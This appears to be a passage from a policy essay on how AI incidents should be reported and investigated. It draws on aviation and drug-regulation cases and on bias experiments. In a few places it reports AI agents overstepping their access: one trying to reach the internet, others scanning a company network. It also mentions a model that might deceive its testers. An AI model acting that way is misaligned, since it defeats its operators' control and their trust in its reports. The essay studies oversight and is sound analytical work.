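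If penalties depend on what a developer knew, fear of them can also stop it from searching its old logs. Yet developers did search them in 2026. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after the Hugging Face breach, other firms quickly identified similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. They did so amid public anger and official investigations, without any new promise of immunity. Scrutiny seems to have increased disclosure, at least for a time.

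A government's response to one incident may affect whether and when companies report the next. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice of a breach of a government website, and had done so in an unacceptable way (Mcguirk, 2026, *Australia's prime minister criticizes OpenAI over government website security breach*). He also said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*). Another developer might conclude that it should report sooner. But if prosecutors charge OpenAI over the breach and ignore the delay, that developer might conclude that it should not report at all.

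### Near misses and candid reports

Existing rules have considerable gaps. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that California officials did not think the Hugging Face breach met the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. According to Hoefer, GovAI recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

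The case for protection is strongest for near misses, because they have no victim to complain. When an OpenAI agent tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, nobody outside the company could have known. Early reports will often be wrong, as OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack was, and a company that expects to be punished for each error will wait to report until its lawyers are satisfied. Plaintiffs and prosecutors can also use a candid report to show what the company knew and when. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit with regulators, when they disclose near misses.

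Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, railways and healthcare. They found few systems that tried to both learn from incidents and hold companies accountable, because the two aims usually call for opposite rules. For example, a voluntary scheme fails if reporters expect fines. They suggested that governments might need a separate system for each aim, and called the ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a body that does not regulate. They also warned that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad. Johnson reported that the board in Senator Markey's bill would not assign fault.

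### The case for compulsion

The ASRS was designed for an industry in which thousands of pilots and controllers each saw things that nobody else did, whereas a few companies develop the most advanced AI and hold the logs of what their agents did. An overseer could demand those logs and fine a company for withholding them, which may well work better than waiting for the company to volunteer them. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observed that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's AI regulation.

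Reporting deadlines alone would not have prevented most of the delays of 2026. If a deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, a developer with poor monitoring can take months to notice one and still report on time. Developers would have to be required to monitor for incidents as well as report them. Penalties for not reporting also deter only companies that expect to be caught, and a company may not expect that if the victim doesn't know about the breach. Services Australia, for example, learned of its own breach from OpenAI.

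Compulsion is less effective at getting people to say what they know. Logs can show that OpenAI's agents were scanning its network on 27 June, but not why the on-call staff thought it was safe to let them continue. Someone has to ask those staff, who may fear losing their jobs or being prosecuted. The ASRS protects individuals, so the closest equivalent in AI would protect engineers rather than their employers. A law could protect an engineer who admits an honest mistake and still allow a fine for a company that hid it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites EU aviation law as proof that a duty to report can coexist with non-punitive treatment of the reporter, and suggests a similar approach for incident reports under the EU's AI Act.

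Protecting companies is harder to defend, because a developer that knowingly ran agents with weak safeguards could escape the consequences by promptly reporting the result. Excluding deliberate violations would help, but someone would then have to investigate whether a violation was deliberate, which would again give the company a reason to be guarded. Anonymity would not work well either. Pilots' organisations agreed to support the ASRS only after the FAA removed the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from the database. There are so few leading AI developers that readers could often identify a company without its name, and removing the model's name would hide what an overseer most needs to know.

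An investigator can promise an engineer that nobody will punish them, but it cannot promise a developer that its report will never lead to a shutdown order, because stopping dangerous systems is one of the reasons for collecting reports. A developer with a profitable model therefore has a reason to be guarded even if investigation and enforcement are split. The engineer's fear is easier to address and may not require a split. In US aviation, NASA only receives and analyses reports, while the FAA can still investigate violations and ground aircraft. An AI body that both investigates and enforces could likewise leave confidential reports to another organisation.

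## Do regulators defend their earlier approvals when something goes wrong?

An oversight body that approved an AI system before an incident has a reason to hesitate before acting on candid reports about it, because its own approval may be one of the causes. It may have accepted a weak test or failed to ask an obvious question, and explaining the incident may require it to find itself at fault.

A regulator's interest in defending its earlier approval can distort an investigation even if nobody lies. Most incidents have several causes, and investigators must choose which to examine first. A regulator that approved an aircraft might study the pilots before the design, or demand stronger proof of a design flaw than of a pilot's error. It might also estimate the remaining danger using the assumptions behind its original approval, and so repeat the original mistake. Waiting gives it more to defend,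 because if it grounds the aircraft in the sixth month, people will ask why it did nothing in the first five.

American regulators left the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the painkiller Vioxx in use after their own staff had calculated that each was dangerous. Defensive bias would explain both decisions, but so would several other things.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input to prevent a stall. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

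On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that pointed pilots to existing procedures for an aircraft that pitches down by itself. The directive did not mention MCAS, according to Aerospace America. In a risk analysis completed on 3 December, FAA staff estimated that the flight control system, if left unchanged, could cause 15 fatal accidents over the service life of the aircraft, FlightGlobal reported. They assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

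The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying. Its leaders expected Boeing to install revised software within about seven months and thought the risk was acceptable until then if airlines briefed their crews, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

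The figure of 15 crashes is less damning than it sounds, because it covered several decades and a fleet that was still growing. Spread evenly over 30 years, it comes to about 0.3 of a crash in seven months. The analysis implied a much lower risk than that, because Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of the roughly 5,000 aircraft on order. Anyone who trusted the analysis could reasonably have expected the new software to arrive before another crash.

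The weakness was the assumption about pilots. A crew whose aircraft had a faulty sensor would face several alarms at once, which one lawmaker called "a cacophony", according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). In September 2019 the NTSB criticised a similar assumption in the aircraft's certification. Boeing had expected pilots to respond promptly to an MCAS failure without testing how they would cope with the other alerts. So after the Lion Air crash, the FAA judged the danger partly by an assumption it had already accepted when it approved the aircraft. This is consistent with defensive bias, but FAA engineers may have sincerely believed the assumption, and might have made it about an aircraft that another agency had approved.

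The FAA's own explanation is a little more incriminating. Roll Call reported that the agency said in 2019 it had used the December analysis to validate its decision to issue the November directive. An analysis that officials use to validate a decision they have already made is a poor test of that decision. But the agency was under attack when it said this, a year after the event, and its statement may not describe what the analysts thought they were doing. Stephen Dickson, who ran the FAA by then, told Congress that "immediate aggressive action was being taken" after the Lion Air crash.

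Thin evidence, rather than a wish to defend its certification, could plausibly explain why the FAA did not ground the MAX after the Lion Air crash. Indonesia's preliminary report of 27 November contained no analysis, and investigators wrote it before they recovered the cockpit voice recorder, according to a briefing paper by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). No other country's regulator grounded the MAX at that point either. Many of them had approvals of their own to protect because they had accepted the FAA's certification. But the NTSB, which had no approval to protect and was helping the Indonesian investigators, did not publicly call for a grounding either.

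The days after the Ethiopian crash are harder to explain this way. China grounded the MAX on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March, while the FAA said it had found no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. The FAA had the most to defend and was among the last regulators to act. But it was also Boeing's home regulator, and a wish to protect an American manufacturer would have caused the same delay.

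The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed both "a lack of transparency" by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report with the benefit of hindsight. Boeing's secrecy helps explain why the FAA underestimated MCAS before the Lion Air crash, but it explains less of what the FAA did afterwards, when the agency knew that the system could bring down an aircraft.

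A lack of staff may also explain the original approval better than the decision to let the aircraft keep flying. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, but by December 2018 it had enough people to produce the risk analysis. A larger team might have tested the 10-second assumption with ordinary crews in a simulator, but the analysis didn't require the FAA to keep the aircraft flying while it waited.

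### Vioxx and the two drug offices

Merck sold the arthritis drug Vioxx from 1999 until it withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. Two offices of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were responsible for the drug's safety. The Office of New Drugs approved medicines and also decided what to do about any dangers that emerged later. The Office of Drug Safety looked for those dangers but could not order a warning or a withdrawal, so it had to persuade the office that had approved the drug.

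David Graham, a senior scientist in the Office of Drug Safety, described the result to the Senate Finance Committee seven weeks after the withdrawal (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). He said the division that approved a drug regarded it as "its own child" and was typically the greatest obstacle to dealing with the drug's dangers. The approving office's immediate reaction to a safety problem was almost always denial, he said, because it could not believe anything was wrong with a drug it had approved.

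By Graham's account, a Merck study before Vioxx was approved found nearly seven times the risk of a heart attack at a low dose. In 2000, a larger Merck trial called VIGOR found five times the risk at a high dose. Merck replied that naproxen, the comparison drug, protected the heart. About 18 months after the trial was published, the FDA added information about heart attacks to the label, but not in the "Warnings" section.

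Graham then studied the records of 1.39 million patients with the health provider Kaiser Permanente. These patients included 26,748 who had taken Vioxx and 40,405 who had taken Celebrex, a competing drug, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with Celebrex, Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden death 3.7 times at high doses and 1.5 times at low doses.

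In August 2004, FDA scientist David Graham wanted to tell a conference that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx. He testified that the director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs suggested in an email that he change his conclusions, because the agency was "not contemplating" such a warning. On 22 September, another official asked why he had even thought to study the question when the FDA had already changed the label. A manager in Graham's own office called the study "a scientific rumor". On 30 September, Merck withdrew the drug without an FDA order, after its own trial found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

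The email is the closest thing to direct evidence of defensive bias in either case. According to Graham, the official started from what the FDA planned to do and asked for a finding to match, rather than asking what the FDA should do if the study was right.

The FDA may have had reasons for not acting other than defending its earlier approval. VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen rather than a placebo, so scientists could reasonably disagree about whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen protective. Graham's own study used medical records rather than random assignment, and the patients who took Vioxx may have differed from the others in ways the records did not capture. Graham complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. That standard would protect any drug already on the market, including one that a different agency had approved. It might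 explain why the FDA did not act, but not why managers would press a scientist to change his conclusions.

Industry pressure is also a plausible explanation. Graham testified that his superiors viewed drug companies as clients, and that one manager thought Merck needed to know his results. Companies' fees paid for much of the FDA's review work. Understaffing is less plausible here, because it can explain why an agency misses a danger but not why its managers resist a completed study. Graham did not mention it.

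His account is detailed and draws partly on documents, but it gives only one side of a bitter quarrel with his own managers. FDA managers tried to discredit him through anonymous phone calls to a group that protects whistleblowers, according to a Washington Post report summarised in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*.

### Proposals for an independent drug safety board

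People had suggested a separation long before Vioxx. Graham recalled that an expert panel in the late 1970s recommended a separate drug safety operation within the FDA. In 1998 the pharmacologist Alastair Wood and two colleagues proposed an independent drug safety board modeled on the NTSB. Even the Office of New Drugs seemed open to some version of this at the Vioxx hearing, where its deputy director, Sandra Kweder, called an independent safety office "an idea worth looking carefully at", according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *‘Independent’ Drug Safety Office Seen As Goal of Senate Vioxx Investigation* (2004).

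Congress did not create a drug safety board separate from the FDA, so there is no such board's record to compare with the FDA's. In 2005 Senators Chuck Grassley and Christopher Dodd introduced a bill for a separate safety centre inside the FDA. It did not pass, and the FDA set up an internal advisory board. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended that the FDA's approval and safety monitoring offices share authority over drugs already on the market. A 2007 law gave the FDA stronger powers over those drugs but left both approval and monitoring with the agency.

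Wood's board would have resembled the NTSB, with the FDA still deciding what to do. The 1970s panel instead wanted the safety operation to have full regulatory authority, so that a body that hadn't approved a drug could both investigate it and act against it. If the problem is that people defend their approvals, this could solve it without separating investigation from shutdown orders. But the solution might not last, because once the new body had reviewed a drug and left it on the market, it would have its own clearance to defend.

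The FDA's actual arrangement was also a kind of split, since the people who looked for dangers could not act on them, but they lacked the NTSB's independence. Such a split does little good if the enforcer can still edit the investigator's findings. Graham said that managers had not cleared his paper for publication although a journal had accepted it. A safety reviewer also told Graham that an official from the office that had approved the bowel drug Lotronex had removed material from her talk the day before she gave it.

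### Experiments on sticking with a decision

Nobody can test how a different regulator would have acted in December 2018, but psychologists have studied a similar question on a small scale by comparing people who made a decision with people who inherited it.

In 1976 Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, while others learned that someone else had chosen. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice themselves gave the chosen division 64.8% of the new money if told it had done badly, and 46.0% if told it had done well. The difference was smaller among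 students who had inherited the choice. People seemed to invest more in a failing division because they had chosen it, which Staw called escalation of commitment.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's materials but changed the investment to advertising or product design. They ran seven comparisons with 365 people in total, all of whom made the first choice themselves. In five of the seven, people gave slightly less to a failing choice than to a successful one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) also had 365 participants and stayed closer to the original task. Participants put more money into the successful division, whether or not they had made the first choice. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication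 and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's result.

Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues left out this step, which may matter for regulators. A regulator that approves an aircraft justifies its decision publicly and at great length, so Staw's version is arguably more realistic. But Armstrong's team kept the written explanation and still found almost no effect.

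*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) is the most relevant test of separation. It gave 123 employees with managerial experience at an engineering firm a scenario in which a $100,000 sales effort was failing after $60,000 of spending. Half were to imagine that they had authorised it, and half that a predecessor had. They could stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 on a 20% chance of success. Thirty of the 60 people responsible for the original decision continued, as did 26 of the 58 who had inherited it, so changing the decision-maker alone made almost no difference.

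Feedback on the original decision mattered more. Among those responsible for it, 21 of 31 continued after hearing that they had shown good judgment, but only 9 of 29 after hearing that they had shown poor judgment. The researchers concluded that a firm might do better to keep its original managers and criticise them. This goes too far, because the wording of the choice also changed. Some people could "save" $40,000 by stopping, while others had to "accept a loss" of $60,000. Still, the result suggests that outside criticism could make a regulator more willing to reverse itself, which favours having a separate investigator even where the regulator keeps the power to decide.

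Responsibility for a decision may also affect persistence less directly than Staw thought. In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who had chosen an option liked it better than people who had not. But people who preferred the option without having chosen it persisted with it just as much. If the same is true of regulators, a new body will help only if its staff do not share the old body's opinions. An investigator who also believed that 99 out of 100 crews would react in time would have been as unconcerned about the MAX as the FAA was.

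### Supervisors and the people they hired

The students' spending decisions are an awkward model for a safety review because they had to spend the money on something. A regulator judges new evidence about something it approved, much as a manager judges an employee he hired.

*Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes a 1988 study by David Schoorman of supervisors' ratings of their employees in a large public organisation. Supervisors gave higher ratings to people they had wanted and helped to hire than to people they had played no part in hiring. They gave lower ratings to people hired against their advice, although this effect was weaker. An overseer might likewise be too lenient with a system it had cleared and too harsh on one it had wanted to stop.

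Schoorman had no independent measure of how good the employees were, so the supervisors may simply have been good at hiring. Angelovski and colleagues addressed this in a laboratory experiment. Participants playing managers chose one candidate and rejected another, then evaluated the work of both, and three outside experts marked the same work. In all four versions of the experiment, the managers were biased, either in favour of the person they had chosen or against the one they had rejected. Paying managers for accurate ratings did not remove the bias, though it made their ratings harsher overall.

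In three of the four versions, employees who had played no part in the hiring were also biased towards the manager's choice, giving it more weight than their own reading of the work. This resembles Graham's complaint that managers in the Office of Drug Safety sided with the office that had approved the drugs. It is a reason to doubt that an agency can solve the problem by giving the review to another of its own teams. However, the stakes were small, the participants were strangers, and the tasks were short business cases with no right answer. Safety evidence is sometimes ambiguous in that way, but physical evidence such as a wrecked aircraft is harder to interpret in a biased way.

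### When accountability helps

Knowing that they will have to answer for their decisions may make regulators more careful, depending on the timing and the audience. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of research on how accountability affects thinking. They found that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares about accuracy and sound reasoning. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to say what it wants to hear. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to focus on justifying what they did.

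Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes some experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to evidence against their own hypothesis, and others in which they became more defensive and more committed to money they had already spent.

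A congressional hearing after a disaster is poorly suited to improving officials' reasoning, because they have already decided, the politicians' views are obvious, and everyone knows how the decision turned out. A permanent outside investigator could do better, because officials would know before approving anything that a competent stranger might later examine how they reached their decision. This may be the best psychological argument for separating investigation from enforcement, and it concerns the quality of the original approval as well as the investigation. Yet the FAA knew when it approved the MAX that the NTSB would examine any American crash, and this evidently did not make it question the assumption about pilots.

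Tetlock and Mellers also warn against judging officials only by their methods or only by results. Officials judged only by their methods may learn to produce impressive paperwork, while those judged only by results may stick with a bad decision in the hope that it will work out. For example, an official who has let an AI system run for three months, and who will lose her job if it proves to have been dangerous all along, has a strong incentive to let it keep running.

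### The outside view

The NTSB does not certify aircraft or run air traffic control, and it regularly faults the FAA, which does both. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Boeing's workers had removed the panel during production and had not reinstalled the four bolts that secured it. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It also listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance and auditing as a contributing cause, because the FAA had not made Boeing correct repeated failures in how it removed parts and documented their removal.

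On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. About six weeks later, the NTSB reported that traffic records from October 2021 to December 2024 showed 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter around a nearby airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In January 2026 the NTSB found that the probable cause included the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and its failures to review the route and to act on earlier recommendations.

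The FAA could have made the same count before anyone died. This is good evidence that an outsider may ask questions that an agency does not ask about its own work. It is weaker evidence of defensive bias, because an overworked agency can neglect its data without trying to protect itself. The NTSB's criticism also doesn't show that the FAA would have cleared itself. The Board has a record to defend too, because an investigator who has recommended the same change for years has a reason to find that the lack of that change caused the next accident.

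The FAA's response to the Alaska Airlines accident is evidence that regulators do not always defend their earlier approvals. The next day, it grounded about 171 similar aircraft, all of which it had approved. The FAA had learned a painful lesson from the earlier MAX crashes, and grounding the aircraft did relatively little harm to its reputation because missing bolts reflected worse on Boeing's factory than on a design the FAA had certified. Still, it withdrew its own clearance before the NTSB could have told it the cause.

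A separate investigator would also have solved only part of the problem in the earlier cases. The FAA's staff had estimated the danger of the MAX, and Graham had measured the danger of Vioxx, but the failure came in acting on those findings. An independent investigator could have published them, which would have made them much harder to ignore. But an enforcer that gave the original clearance would still have to decide whether its own decision was wrong.

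### The cases that nobody investigates

The 737 MAX and Vioxx are famous because people died. A regulator that quickly withdraws an approval may prevent the disaster that would have led to a hearing, and there is usually nothing to investigate when it rightly stands by one. We therefore cannot use a collection of disasters to estimate how often regulators wrongly defend their approvals, or to judge whether another body would do so less often.

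Graham told the senators that he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs in his career and that only two were still on the market. The FDA had approved these drugs, and either the agency or the companies eventually withdrew most of them. Some withdrawals were slow. The diabetes drug Rezulin left the British market in December 1997 but stayed on the American one until March 2000. This is Graham's own account of his record, and the drugs he challenged were presumably among the most dangerous.

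Hindsight makes the famous cases look clearer than they were. Everyone at the Boeing 737 MAX hearing in December 2019 knew which of the FAA's many safety analyses had mattered. A year earlier, officials had to pick it out from among warnings that would not be followed by a crash. Some of those warnings, but not all, would still have justified a temporary grounding.

A fair test would cover every serious warning about an approved product, including the false alarms. It would compare officials who had given the approval with officials who had inherited it, to see who acted sooner and who was right more often. Staff turnover in large agencies would provide some of these comparisons. Barton and colleagues ran a similar test with an imaginary sale, but the managers in their experiment did not have to defend a published approval or explain any deaths.

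## Does building a case bias the decision to act on it?

An agency that has spent months building a case against an AI system may be too quick to stop it, whereas one that approved the system may be too slow. Lawyers have long complained that bodies that both investigate and judge are too quick to act on their own cases, especially in competition law and professional licensing.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates companies it suspects of fixing prices or abusing a dominant position, brings the charges, and then decides whether the companies broke the law. Wouter Wils, who has worked for the Commission, weighed the advantages and disadvantages of this system in *The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function* (2004). He was concerned about confirmation bias, hindsight bias and the wish to show results.

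Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that fits a theory one already holds, and to give it too much weight. *A Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) gives the example of five teenagers convicted of a 1989 attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park. In 2002 another man confessed, his DNA matched the evidence, and a judge overturned the convictions. A prosecutor from the original case was still certain that the five were guilty. She suggested that the man had finished an attack they started, although none of them had mentioned him when they confessed. Similarly, an investigator convinced that an AI model deceives its testers could take an honest answer as a subtler deception.

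Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable than it was. An investigator who knows about the attack on Hugging Face may see the failed attempt of 8 May as an obvious warning, think the developer was more reckless than it was, and want a harsher response. A separate enforcer would not remove this bias, because its staff would also know about the attack.

The wish to show results is easier to keep out of the decision. After a long and expensive investigation, officials may be embarrassed to announce that the system was safe to run all along. Someone who did not order the investigation has less reason to be embarrassed. But an enforcement agency may also want to show results, and it may count its shutdown orders as achievements no matter who collected the evidence.

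### Committing to a suspect

*The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes an experiment by Barbara O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth in which people read a police file and said halfway through who they thought the murderer was. Nearly all of them named the obvious suspect. A stronger suspect emerged in the second half, but they still tended to suspect the first one. The bias was weaker in a second experiment, in which the researchers asked people to think of reasons their suspect might be innocent.

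O'Brien also tested whether investigators become more biased when their job is to persuade. She gave 123 students a detailed file on a shooting. The early evidence pointed to Bill Briggs, whom the victim had fired several months earlier. Later reports weakened the case against him. The shooting had probably happened an hour later than the police first thought, there was cocaine in the victim's bedroom, and the victim's nephew had a gambling problem and stood to inherit a fortune.

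Some of the students expected to be rated on how persuasively they could argue a position of their choice to a jury. Others expected to be assessed on their methods, or on whether they had solved the crime, and a control group expected no assessment. Everyone then picked the three most promising lines of inquiry from a list of 25. Students preparing to persuade picked an average of 1.54 that focused on Briggs, compared with 1.05 in the control group. They also thought the awkward evidence did less damage to the case against him, though on average they still thought it weakened the case a little.

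O'Brien repeated the experiment with 96 people and a prize for the best performance, but without asking anyone to name a suspect. People preparing to persuade picked an average of 1.63 lines of inquiry about Briggs, compared with about 1.0 in the control groups. Some of the other differences were weaker than before. In both studies, people who expected to be assessed on their methods did no better than the control group. O'Brien thought this might be because they had no training in good methods.

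These findings complicate the case for separating investigation from enforcement. An investigator who cannot order a shutdown has to persuade someone who can, and having to persuade others made O'Brien's participants more biased. A combined body has nobody to persuade unless the developer appeals. A split might still reduce the bias if the investigator's job is to explain the incident, as the NTSB's is, and its reputation does not depend on how many systems the enforcer stops. O'Brien's participants were not professionals, and their decisions did not affect real suspects. But she doubted that experience would protect prosecutors from the bias, since doctors and bankers show similar biases in their own work.

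### Does a new decision-maker help?

If investigators become attached to their cases, someone else could decide whether to act on them. *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2018) tested this with 60 Swedish police officers. Each officer read 12 short cases. In four, they decided whether to arrest the suspect, and in the other eight they were told what a colleague or a prosecutor had decided. They then wrote interrogation questions and rated how much they trusted the suspect's denial or confession.

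Interrogators asked arrested suspects more questions that assumed guilt, no matter who had made the arrest. On a scale from 1 (assumed innocence) to 7 (assumed guilt), their questions averaged 5.2 for arrested suspects and 4.4 for the rest. Using a new interrogator therefore did little to reduce the bias, because the arrest itself suggested guilt. An enforcer who receives an investigator's file might react in the same way.

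The ratings of trust did depend on who had decided whether to arrest the suspect. Officers trusted suspects they had chosen not to arrest more than suspects they had arrested (3.7 versus 2.8 on a seven-point scale). When a colleague or prosecutor had decided, there was no clear difference. Officers also trusted suspects they had let go themselves more than suspects a prosecutor had let go, which looks more like defending a decision to release someone than building a case against them. Officers may have let go the suspects they already believed, but the researchers checked for this and found no sign that it explained the results.

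A judge's role is closer to that of an agency deciding on a shutdown. In a similar experiment, 64 Swedish judges read eight cases. They rated the evidence as stronger and were more likely to convict when they had ordered the defendant's pretrial detention themselves than when a colleague had ordered it. Selection may also explain some of this difference, since judges presumably detained the defendants they thought most likely to be guilty. The experiment is still the most direct evidence here that a combined body would be too ready to act on its own case. Its result contrasts with that of the experiment on a failing sales effort, where a new decision-maker made almost no difference.

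Lidén and her colleagues reported in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter* (2019) that Swedish prosecutors assessed evidence in a reasonably balanced way before and while deciding whether to charge a suspect, but leaned towards guilt afterwards. If investigators of AI incidents behave similarly, the best time to bring in someone new is just after the agency formally accuses a developer or declares a system dangerous.

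### What American law allows

The leading American case on combining the jobs of investigating a case and deciding it is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Duane Larkin was a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. Wisconsin's medical examining board, whose members were practising doctors, investigated whether he had worked under another name, let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions and illegally split fees. It questioned witnesses at a closed hearing, where Larkin's lawyer could listen but not cross-examine them. The board then announced a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A federal district court blocked the second hearing, ruling that the board could not fairly judge charges from its own investigation.

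The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that officials are honest and required the challenger to show an unacceptable risk of bias under "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness". It compared the board to a judge who issues an arrest warrant and later presides over the trial. Finding enough evidence to bring a charge is different from finding the charge proved, so the board could later clear the doctor without admitting a mistake.

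That is logically correct, but it is less convincing as a description of how people decide. The Swedish judges also made two separate decisions under different standards, and the first still seems to have affected the second. Redish and McCall (2018), in *Due Process Free Expression and the Administrative State*, called the ruling "embarrassingly poorly reasoned" and objected that it lets agencies do what would be unconstitutional in a court. But the Supreme Court did not say that combining the jobs was wise. It called the argument against doing so "substantial", noted that Congress had separated them to different degrees in different agencies, and left courts free to intervene where particular facts made the risk too high.

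The Court also cited a 1962 case in which the old Civil Aeronautics Board had published a report blaming an accident on a pilot's error, then heard his appeal against the suspension of his rating to fly airliners. A federal appeals court allowed this, partly because Congress had required the Board to investigate and report the causes of accidents. The NTSB similarly finds causes and hears appeals, so its combination of roles has some legal support, whatever the effect on its members' judgment.

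In *Withrow*, the Court was more cautious about defensive bias. It said in a footnote that letting a decision-maker review its own earlier decisions "raises problems that are not present here", because Wisconsin's board was not reviewing its own decision. It cited rulings that someone other than the original decision-maker must carry out a review the law requires. That matters for any AI law that would have an agency reconsider its own shutdown order, as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would. But the distinction is not sharp, because the Court also accepted that a judge may rehear a case after a higher court has reversed the judge's first decision.

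In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that a judge may not hear a case after having had significant personal involvement, as a prosecutor, in a critical decision about it. As Philadelphia's district attorney, Ronald Castille had authorised his office to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Nearly 30 years later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania's highest court, Castille refused to step aside from Williams's case and joined the decision to reinstate the death sentence.

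The two rulings are consistent if one distinguishes an institution from the people in it. An AI agency could lawfully both investigate incidents and order shutdowns, but an official who led the case against a developer and then became head of the agency might have to leave the shutdown decision to someone else. How far *Williams* applies outside criminal cases is less certain.

### Walls inside an agency

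Congress tried to get some of the benefits of separation without creating a second agency. Under section 554(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise the people who do, except as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings.

State agencies also separate building a case from deciding it. In Minnesota, one government lawyer commonly represents an agency's staff in a licensing case while another advises the board that will decide it, according to Mitchell Hamline's *MAP Chapter 3.7* (2015). After the district court ruled against it, Wisconsin's medical board began assigning each new case to a single member for investigation and kept the other members out of that work.

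This kind of separation stops investigators from privately telling the decision-maker about evidence that the company has had no chance to answer. It also gives the decision to someone who did not spend months on the case. However, section 554(d) exempts the members who head an agency, whose decisions matter most. They can approve an investigation, read its results, vote to file a complaint and then decide whether their own staff have proved it.

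The section also exempts applications for initial licences, so if Congress required a licence for advanced AI models, the same staff could test a model and help decide whether to approve it. The section applies only where another law requires a decision on the record after a hearing, so it probably would not cover an emergency order to shut down a model. Congress could write stricter rules for an AI agency.

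Even a complete ban on contact between investigators and decision-makers would leave some influence in place, because they would still share a budget, a reputation and probably a boss. Information can also pass between the two groups. O'Brien describes research on analysts whom the Dutch police bring in to look for alternative explanations of a crime. Analysts who knew the detectives' theory were more likely to reach a similar one, despite their expertise and instructions to be objective.

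A separate enforcer has the same difficulty, because it eventually has to read the investigator's report. It could reduce the report's influence by forming a provisional view from the logs and the developer's explanation before it reads the investigator's conclusions. A combined body could do this too if it kept its decision-makers away from the investigation. It could also require its staff to write out the best explanation of the incident that is consistent with the system being safe, much as O'Brien and Ellsworth asked their participants to do.

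### The case for one body

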